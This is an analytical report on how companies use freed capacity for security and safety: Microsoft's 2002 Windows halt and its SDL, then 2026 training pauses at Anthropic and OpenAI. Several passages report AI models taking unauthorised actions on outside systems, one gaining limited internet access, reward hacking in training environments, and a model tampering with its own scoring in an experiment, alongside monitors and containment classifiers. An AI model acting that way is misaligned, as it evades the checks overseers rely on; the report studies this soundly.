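The later figures may include training and reviews outside the halt itself, and Microsoft published them when it had a secure new product to advertise. The July 2002 figures are probably the best guide to the halt, though Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reports that Lipner thought $100 million was "probably on the low end". That is about $12,000 per engineer for two months, or $70,000 a year, which seems low for a developer's salary, benefits and office. The $100 million was less than 7 percent of one quarter's profit.

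The delay caused by the halt is harder to estimate. Microsoft had hoped to release the new server system by the end of 2001 and had already postponed it to the first half of 2002. eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again* reported that in March Microsoft moved the date to the second half of the year, partly because of the security work. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) suspected that other development problems could be to blame. The product came out in April 2003, so a two-month halt can explain only part of the wait.

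### Fewer published flaws

Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in a product that customers already use. By its own count, it issued 40 bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 Server and nine for Windows Server 2003 in the first 320 days after each system's release, a fall of 78 percent. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins for the older system and 24 for the newer one, a fall of 61 percent. The counts must use different rules, but the newer system had far fewer bulletins in both.

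The number of published flaws depends on both how many exist and how hard outsiders look for them. Suppose that Windows 2000 had 400 serious flaws and outsiders found 10 percent of them in 320 days, which gives the 40 bulletins. If they also found 10 percent in the new system, its nine bulletins would imply 90 flaws. But if they found only 5 percent, perhaps because few companies had installed it yet, it would have had 180 flaws, and the true improvement would be 55 percent. The bulletin counts could also understate the improvement, since the worms had probably encouraged more people to search for flaws in Windows by 2003.

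Severity ratings add another difficulty because Microsoft had no formal rating system when Windows 2000 came out and rated its bulletins afterwards. In the new version of Windows, Microsoft also turned off or reduced the privileges of more than 20 services that had previously been ready to run. This protected customers, because an attacker can't enter through a service that isn't running, but the flaws in those services could remain.

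The halt was also not the only difference between the two systems. Microsoft had completely redesigned IIS, for instance, and issued just one bulletin for the new version in the two years after release. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) also compared bulletins for the database SQL Server and the email server Exchange before and after security reviews. Each comparison involves a single product, but bulletins for an ageing product may fall anyway once people have found its more obvious flaws. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

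### Slammer, Blaster and a second diversion

The halt could do little to protect customers who kept running older software. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, because many customers had not installed the patch. When Windows Server 2003 launched, MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that Microsoft would have to keep patching at the same rate for several years.

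The Blaster worm of August 2003 was more embarrassing because it exploited a serious flaw that thousands of trained engineers had missed in Windows Server 2003. The flaw was a buffer overrun, a well-known kind of mistake in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess can carry an attacker's instructions. Windows 2000 and Windows XP had the same flaw, and the worm spread widely on them.

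After the halt, Microsoft built Windows Server 2003 with a compiler option that checks for buffer overruns while a program runs. Lipner explained in 2002 that the option would not stop developers from writing such flaws but would usually turn an attack into an error. This is probably why the Blaster worm did not spread on Windows Server 2003.

Microsoft then disrupted its plans again by delaying work on the next version of Windows to produce Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP, according to InternetNews' *Ballmer Beats Security Drum*. So the 2002 halt had not been enough, and the company needed another scare before it gave its most common desktop system the same attention.

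### From a halt to a standing rule

Lipner and Howard wrote that the work squeezed into a few weeks during the halts should have been spread throughout a project. If Microsoft had just sent everyone back to building features, new code would have brought new flaws, much as skipped maintenance does in a capability trap. Instead, in 2004 senior executives approved the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for every stage of development.

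Under the SDL, a product team gets a security adviser when it starts planning and agrees on exit criteria for security. It builds threat models during design, when changes take the least work, and runs automated checks as it writes the code. Near the end it holds a shorter version of the 2002 halt. Two to six months before the software is finished, a separate central security team does a final review.

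The rule covered any software that would handle personal information, connect to the internet or run in an organisation. Games for very young children were among the few exceptions. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year. Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for their own security and have to provide the staff for it.

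This in effect reserved part of each team's time for security, since no team could skip the tasks, but the SDL did not fix the number of hours. The final review gave executives a picture of the risks rather than just a pass or fail, and they still had to decide what to do about them. Compliance was also hard to check. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, pointed out that a developer might say yes when asked about a code review, but "what does that mean?" (eWeek's *New Security Rules to Raise Windows*).

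### Mostly repair, with some new methods

During the halt, engineers mostly did security and quality work, looking for known kinds of flaws in an existing product and fixing them. They mostly used methods Microsoft already had. Howard and David LeBlanc had finished their textbook, *Writing Secure Code*, before the halt began, and the .NET team had tried out the procedure.

Still, the company learned things that others could use. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) described a new process and lessons for future projects. By 2005 Microsoft's security team had concluded that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the process and that hiring people to break into finished software was a poor way to make it secure. These conclusions were the opinions of experienced staff rather than experimental results, but they concerned software development in general, and Microsoft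 published them.

The more technical research happened largely outside the halt. According to Howard, after the worms Microsoft's research division began work on tools to find security bugs, and the compiler team started to think about automatic defences. These specialists had time to build something new. The 8,500 engineers had a two-month deadline and a product to release, and half a day of training would not have made many of them security researchers. An AI company that moves engineers to safety for a few weeks could expect results similar to the halt's if it has methods as well established as those in Howard and LeBlanc's textbook.

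### The stolen key of 2023

A former member of Microsoft's security response team wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the memo still gave security staff leverage. In 2022 Microsoft reported that the SDL remained in force and that the company had extended it to cloud services and AI. It also had more than 8,500 security experts, roughly the number of engineers it had moved to security work for two months in 2002.

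In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained one of the secret signing keys Microsoft uses to confirm users' identities. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

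Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft did this by hand for its consumer accounts but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished an automatic system, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have been retired in March 2021. A second mistake let a key for consumer accounts give access to the email of companies and governments. Microsoft noticed none of this until the State Department, which had paid extra for detailed logs, reported unusual activity.

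The board quoted Gates's memo at length and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the company consider giving new cloud features lower priority until it had made substantial security improvements, which is close to what Gates had ordered 22 years earlier.

Microsoft still had the SDL in 2023. Gates and Lipner had designed their effort for software that customers installed and ran themselves, whereas the worst failures in 2023 were in how Microsoft ran its own service. But the company had known about that danger for years. Google rebuilt its identity systems after a 2009 attack that security researchers attribute to the same hackers, and it made key replacement automatic where possible. The board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address the threat. A company can therefore keep a rule for twenty years while becoming less willing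 to spend money on problems the rule doesn't cover.

A precaution is also more likely to last if it needs little continuing effort. Nobody has to remember a compiler option once it is part of the standard build, but replacing keys by hand takes staff time and can disrupt customers, so managers under pressure have a reason to put it off. For the same reason, any automatic protections from Anthropic's security effort in 2026 are more likely to last after the engineers return to other work.

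### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into the email accounts of some of its staff. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying features. Microsoft also tied part of its top executives' pay to security, which Gates had not done in his memo.

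In September 2024 Microsoft reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative, four times as many as Gates had counted in 2002. The figure totals hours from across the company, so it does not show how many engineers stopped building features or how much of the work they would have done anyway. As in 2002, Microsoft gave the order after a public embarrassment, not after a period of spare capacity.

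Microsoft reported at the same time that it had begun replacing its main signing keys automatically. The automatic replacement could well outlast the initiative, because it would continue unless managers decided to stop it.

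## Staff reassignments and training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work to improve safety, much as Microsoft did with Windows in 2002. Anthropic moved engineers to security in April and delayed the training of its next model in November, while OpenAI paused some of its training in August. These are the most direct tests so far of how a frontier AI company uses capacity it frees up, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

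### Anthropic's security effort in April

In early April, Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was powerful enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that the existing access controls couldn't handle.

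Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had strict exit criteria, and most had met them by early summer.

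Anthropic freed capacity. If the 150 engineers were away for two or three months, they did 25 to 38 person-years of work. But delivery pressure eased only because managers stopped new features. Managers had already decided how the engineers would spend the time, so other teams had little chance to claim it. The exit criteria also made it harder for a product team to call its engineers back early.

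It is less clear how much of the time went to safety. Reliability means keeping the service running, which customers would have wanted anyway, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on it. The results it listed are all security work. Engineers cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. They also made internal services confirm each other's identity, retired old infrastructure and improved monitoring. A good product engineer can do much of this without training in alignment, which probably helped Anthropic move so many people at once.

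### A month's freeze on training environments

In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a task, such as repairing a program, together with the software that scores the model's attempts. If the scoring is faulty, the model can earn rewards without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic has found that these faulty environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February, it had thrown away three days of training on a version of Mythos after seeing signs of reward hacking.

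By the spring, staff were building environments faster than they could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and the problems piled up. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

During the freeze, the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the system while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged problems, ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, in more than 10 percent of the environments then in use, and returned those environments to training only after repair.

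A freeze on building environments has a lasting effect only if staff build more slowly or check faster afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that staff build 100 environments a week and can check 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting to be checked. If building stops, the checkers clear them in two and a half weeks. But if everyone then returns to the old routine, another 200 will be waiting ten weeks later.

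Anthropic tried to change the routine. Training environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and reviewers had to recertify each repaired environment before it could enter another training run. The company gave no figures for how fast its staff now build and check environments, so outsiders can't tell whether the backlog will return.

This was quality work on the company's own training process. It may well have made the next models safer than a few research papers would have, but other developers learned little from the repairs themselves.

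### What the spring effort missed

In July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic's engineers had spent the spring protecting the company's own systems, but the incidents it reported in July took place in an outside organisation's test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that this security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

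The work on training environments also had gaps. Reviewers sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm, which left a flawed environment in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents, but also that worse incidents would have happened without the spring effort.

Exit criteria could not have prevented this, because a team can meet all of them and still miss a danger that nobody listed. Finding such dangers takes people who have time to investigate problems no one has asked them to look at.

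After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Engineers used the time to build a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. They also strengthened the isolation of the riskiest tests, and the company asked outside testers to follow a common set of practices. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

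These results were again security work. But Anthropic had also begun to study why its models behaved as they did, partly by using interpretability methods to examine their internal state. That work will count as safety research if it explains more than these incidents.

### The experiment on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic published one clear piece of safety research alongside its account of the spring and summer. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried hard to get high scores and was willing to take harmful actions to do so, including tampering with its scoring. The version from before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

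Comparing the model with its earlier self is a good way to isolate the effect of the flawed environments. The experiment is also useful to other developers, since they train their models by similar methods. However, the researchers used only environments with this kind of flaw, and an ordinary mixture with a few bad environments might have a much smaller effect.

Anthropic describes the experiment as early research into how misalignment arises, and its alignment team's blog gives a fuller account. The company does not credit the experiment to the engineers it reassigned or to the freeze. The alignment team might have run it even if no one had changed jobs in April.

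Still, the researchers depended on quality-control work. Monitors had caught models exploiting some of the 80 environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating. Some of the 80 may have been discovered during the freeze, though Anthropic does not say so. People who fix faults can therefore help research without doing any themselves, provided they record the faults and share the records.

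### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July incident involving its models and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to a pause once a model reached that level. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had never before paused development over safety.

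OpenAI had thus made part of the decision years earlier, before it knew what it would lose by pausing. Anthropic once had a similar rule, which required it to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted, but still slowed down three times later that year. OpenAI's rule was still in place when it first applied, but the company was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had a decent reason to rewrite it, since most of the text dated from 2023. But a company that rewrites a rule when it first has to follow it could easily end up with a weaker one.

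The pause freed some capacity, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, and OpenAI did not explain what it did with the chips meant for it. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only dollar figure in Forlini's report is an estimate by outside experts that the computing needed to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI spends $15 million on compute in less than three hours.

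Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI as shifting resources towards safety. The best evidence for this is the order in which OpenAI restarted work. Many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI put safety and alignment jobs first in the queue. For at least a few weeks, safety researchers had the kind of priority that the Superalignment team never got under the quarterly compute budget.

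Most of the work was security. Engineers isolated training jobs from the internet and from each other, and extended monitoring to many previously unmonitored jobs. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

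This monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If inference used 60 percent of the compute in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring would increase the run's total compute by 12 percent. It would add nothing to pretraining. Still, OpenAI has committed to using this extra compute permanently, and the chips that do the monitoring are no longer available for research of any kind.

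OpenAI also did quality work by starting to use its existing alignment techniques at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about what they had done. The company promised to publish more of its alignment research soon, but did not report any new findings from the pause.

Despite the August measures, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet in September, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Training had resumed by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and set its strongest models to attack them. The company also published an account of what those models found. OpenAI did this work to protect its own systems, but it came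 closer to research than the August work did, because other developers also need to know how well they can contain a capable model.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that the company will review its progress by January and may wait longer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

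Press accounts of Amodei's essay differ on how many people moved. EconoTimes reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that Anthropic planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that mentions only one group of more than 100. In both accounts, the staff came mainly from the teams that make the models more capable, so Anthropic moved people it would have liked to keep there.

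Probably far fewer people will do safety research. If Anthropic divided 100 people equally among the four areas, 25 would join alignment, and some of those would improve the next model rather than learn anything new. The other 75 would mostly do security work.

Anthropic did not say what happened to the chips. Giving them all to safety could have raised safety's share of the company's research and development compute from about 6 percent, its level in one week of July 2026, to about 16 percent. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's final training runs need a share similar to OpenAI's in 2024, which was about a tenth. But smaller capability experiments continued during the delay and may well have used some of the chips. In a footnote quoted by TechCrunch, Amodei expected those experiments to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

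Nearly all the work planned for the delay was repair and protection. Engineers were to look for vulnerabilities, set up highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and replace outside software with their own. Others were to clean up training environments and pretraining data. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but it is unknown how many of these the reassigned staff fixed.

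Along with the delay, Anthropic announced an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety, security and alignment work can start immediately, so safety researchers will have two weeks with each such model before capability researchers can use it. This is a kind of reserved share, but it reserves a model and not the staff or chips needed to study it. Two weeks is enough for tests and short experiments, but few research projects finish that quickly.

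### Mostly fixes

The table sorts the main results that the two companies reported.

| Result | Company | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter access to model weights and internal systems | Anthropic, from April | Security |
| Repair of more than 10 percent of training environments | Anthropic, from April | Quality |
| Classifier that stops models leaving a test environment | Anthropic, August | Security |
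| Experiment on 80 flawed environments | Anthropic, August | Safety research, not credited to freed staff |
| Wider monitoring and stronger isolation | OpenAI, August | Security |
| Existing alignment techniques at more stages of training | OpenAI, August | Quality |
| Attacks by its own models on offline environments | OpenAI, October | Security, with findings that others can use |
| Restricted clusters and cleaner training data | Anthropic, planned in November | Security and quality |

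It is too soon to expect much research from the November transfers. The April effort has had more time, but nobody has yet traced a research finding to it. However, both companies assigned people to close particular gaps, and neither had promised that the freed time would produce research.

How much this matters depends on whether the main danger comes from careless engineering or from unsolved research problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei believes companies can make the risks acceptable through "operational excellence" and moderate caution. If that is correct, engineers who secure systems and clean up training data are doing much of what safety requires. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate for superintelligence.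 If nobody yet knows how to align such a system, more careful engineering can't replace the research needed to find out.

### Was extra time useless in 2023?

Amodei's case for slowing down rests on the claim that researchers can learn much more from current models than from earlier ones. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cheating. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

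The experiment on 80 environments supports him. It tested whether a model that had learned to cheat in training would go on to take long series of harmful actions, which a model from 2023 could hardly have done. The summer's incidents also gave researchers real behaviour to explain, which they previously had to imagine.

But time for safety research was more useful in 2023 than Amodei allows. That year, OpenAI's alignment researchers used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. Later that year, OpenAI's new Superalignment team studied weak-to-strong generalization with the models it had. Research methods also take years to mature. If companies had given interpretability researchers another year in 2023, those researchers might now have better tools for examining the models that Amodei finds so informative.

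His argument could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely. In 2028 an executive could argue that the models of 2026 had been too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the latest ones. Amodei would presumably answer that current models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can study the dangerous behaviour itself. That is a reasonable threshold for slowing down, though more capable models may fail in ways that today's do not.

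Even if researchers could make good use of extra time, companies might not let them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August and was soon to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A delay by one company does not remove that pressure.

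### How much time six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the November delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026) considers this a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimate is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

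The transfer of staff probably matters more for safety research than the delay. Suppose that 300 people in the industry work on safety, in line with Olson's rough estimate of a few hundred at most. Three extra days give them 900 person-days of work. If 100 people join them for six five-day weeks, they add 3,000 person-days, and far more if they stay for a year. The new people will be less productive at first, and many of them will work on security. Even so, critics who consider only the length of the delay seem to overlook the larger part of what Anthropic did.

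Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies again to each new model. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

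Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any of these delays. He thinks a slowdown that long requires an international agreement because the United States' lead over China is much shorter. If he is right, a company that uses its six weeks perfectly will still complete only a tiny part of the research.

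### Can a pause set alignment research back?

Some people oppose pauses because they think pauses harm the research they are supposed to help. Most simply, a pause can stop safety experiments too. OpenAI gave alignment jobs priority when it restarted work in August, which means some of them had been waiting along with everything else. Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity tests after the July incidents, and in April it had let security override research without saying whether that included safety research. A company that stops work because its systems are insecure can't easily exempt the people who study its most dangerous models.

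Falling behind is a more lasting problem. If a company pauses alone, its safety researchers may end up studying weaker models than its rivals have, and the company may lose influence. Amodei hopes to draw other companies into a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, and he thinks this works better for a company in the lead.

The size of Anthropic's lead therefore matters. The day before the announcement, CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's real plan was to race to the most capable AI it could control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay would use up all of it, leaving none for when Anthropic's models became more dangerous.

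That may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had also been slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had delayed it by about as much time. Anthropic also kept its current models, and if they are an almost endless source of insight, its alignment researchers will not run out of things to study by January. The argument that pauses weaken research applies much more strongly to a long halt by one company than to a six-week pause.

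### Checking that the delay is real

Another commenter on the same post asked whether the delay was just good publicity, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. In that case, the delay would have been a normal gap in its schedule and would have freed no capacity.

One reply in Anthropic's defence was that an employee would expose such a public statement if it were false. The other was that Anthropic would be foolish to lose trust for such a small gain. Both are plausible, and transferring senior staff would be a disruptive way to support a pretence. But employees do not always speak up, especially under exit agreements like the ones OpenAI once used.

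Embedded evaluators could settle the matter while relying less on anyone's courage. These are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. In September Anthropic committed to admitting them permanently (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei described them as the key to verifying any promise about pacing. In October the company gave six METR staff this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR has since used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's progress is accelerating, so its staff can evidently see more than the public can.

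To check the delay, evaluators would need the training schedule from before the decision, which would show whether Anthropic had planned to start in November. Compute logs would show how Anthropic used the chips instead. Lists of team members from October, January and the following summer would show who moved to safety and whether they stayed. The last list would be the most informative, because a product launch or a rival's new model could lead Anthropic to move people back long after press coverage had faded.

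But evaluators may have no reason to ask for that list. Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, but Anthropic hasn't promised how long its announced staff transfer will last. If it promised to keep those employees on safety work for a year, or until published exit criteria were met, METR could report whether it had kept that promise.

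## Research capacity freed by AI systems

Anthropic had to stop some of its engineers' other work in 2026 to move them to security and alignment. AI systems could free capacity without stopping other work by taking over routine tasks such as writing and correcting code. They can also do some research, so a company could run more copies of a model on safety problems even if it couldn't hire more people. This is the newest version of the promise that people will do safety research once they have time for it.

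### What people do with the hours AI saves

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how 132 of the company's engineers and researchers used its model, Claude, in August 2025. They said they used it in 59 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive as a result. On most kinds of task they spent a little less time than before and produced considerably more.

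The staff estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, which comes to about 16 percent of all their work. This included interactive charts, documentation, extra testing, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Anthropic also analysed records from its coding tool, Claude Code, and classed 8.6 percent of the tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would usually have put off.

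Like the extra Kickstarter projects that students posted during college breaks, this added work ranged from ambitious ideas to minor ones.

Teams often used Claude to do more of their existing work. Building new features made up 54.6 percent of the pretraining team's use of Claude Code, and much of that was running extra experiments. Understanding code made up 48.9 percent of the security team's use. Visual displays, often charts of data, made up 7.5 percent of the alignment and safety team's use, a larger share than for most teams. If AI makes every team equally more productive, a company does more safety research without raising safety's share of its work.

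Anthropic could not tell how its staff spent the hours they saved. They may have done more engineering, checked Claude's output or finished work earlier. The answers were not anonymous, and enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply. People also misjudge their own speed. METR had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them on code they knew well.

In a much larger study of ordinary workplaces, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to employment data. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week.

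The workers' recorded hours did not fall, so they probably spent most of the saved time on other tasks or on breaks at work. Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers. Some teachers, for instance, had to watch for pupils who cheated with AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a later version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard, concludes that employers absorb AI by reorganising work, including by giving people new tasks overseeing AI.

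Three percent is a small saving, though chatbots have improved greatly since 2024. How the time is distributed may matter as much as the amount. Agrawal and colleagues found that long, shared blocks of free time, such as college breaks, helped people with complex projects. An hour saved a few minutes at a time over a week doesn't provide such a block. A manager would have to combine those minutes for anyone to do much research, for example by giving a team one free week every few months.

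Overseeing AI systems uses up some of the time they free. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and pass the 50 or so most urgent to people, IT之家 reports. Fifty cases are manageable, unlike the backlog of suspicious training environments that had built up by spring 2026. If AI speeds up building more than checking, safety staff can end up with less free time than before.

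### Twice the pace at Anthropic

By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, but it used Claude to grade the tasks, so the figures' accuracy depends on how well Claude judged its own contribution.

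The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower.

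METR's researchers credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though they called this a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up.

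Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

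Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

AI has added a great deal of research capacity at Anthropic, and much of it has gone into making models more capable. But METR measured only capabilities, so safety research could have sped up just as much without affecting the benchmarks.

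### Why faster researchers need more chips

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than that. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute a company trains it with and how good the company's methods are. If each normally accounts for half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because they must supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5. If methods normally account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

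Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experimental compute are equally important:

pace of improvement = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each had ten days for every day that passed. The company's staff have informally estimated about 12 times.

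Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but extra compute for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli's calculation uses a similar model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress varies with labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45.

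In the same model, two teams with equal help from AI can progress at different speeds. The table assumes that AI makes each team's labour ten times as productive.

| Labour | Compute for experiments | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | Doubled | 4.8 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

If managers give capability researchers enough chips to match their higher productivity but leave the safety team's chips unchanged, capability research speeds up nearly three times as much as safety research. Such a shortage may slow safety research less, because it usually needs less compute. If labour had an exponent of 0.8 in safety research, ten times the labour would make the research 6.3 times as fast without extra chips, though it would still fall behind a team that got both more labour and more chips.

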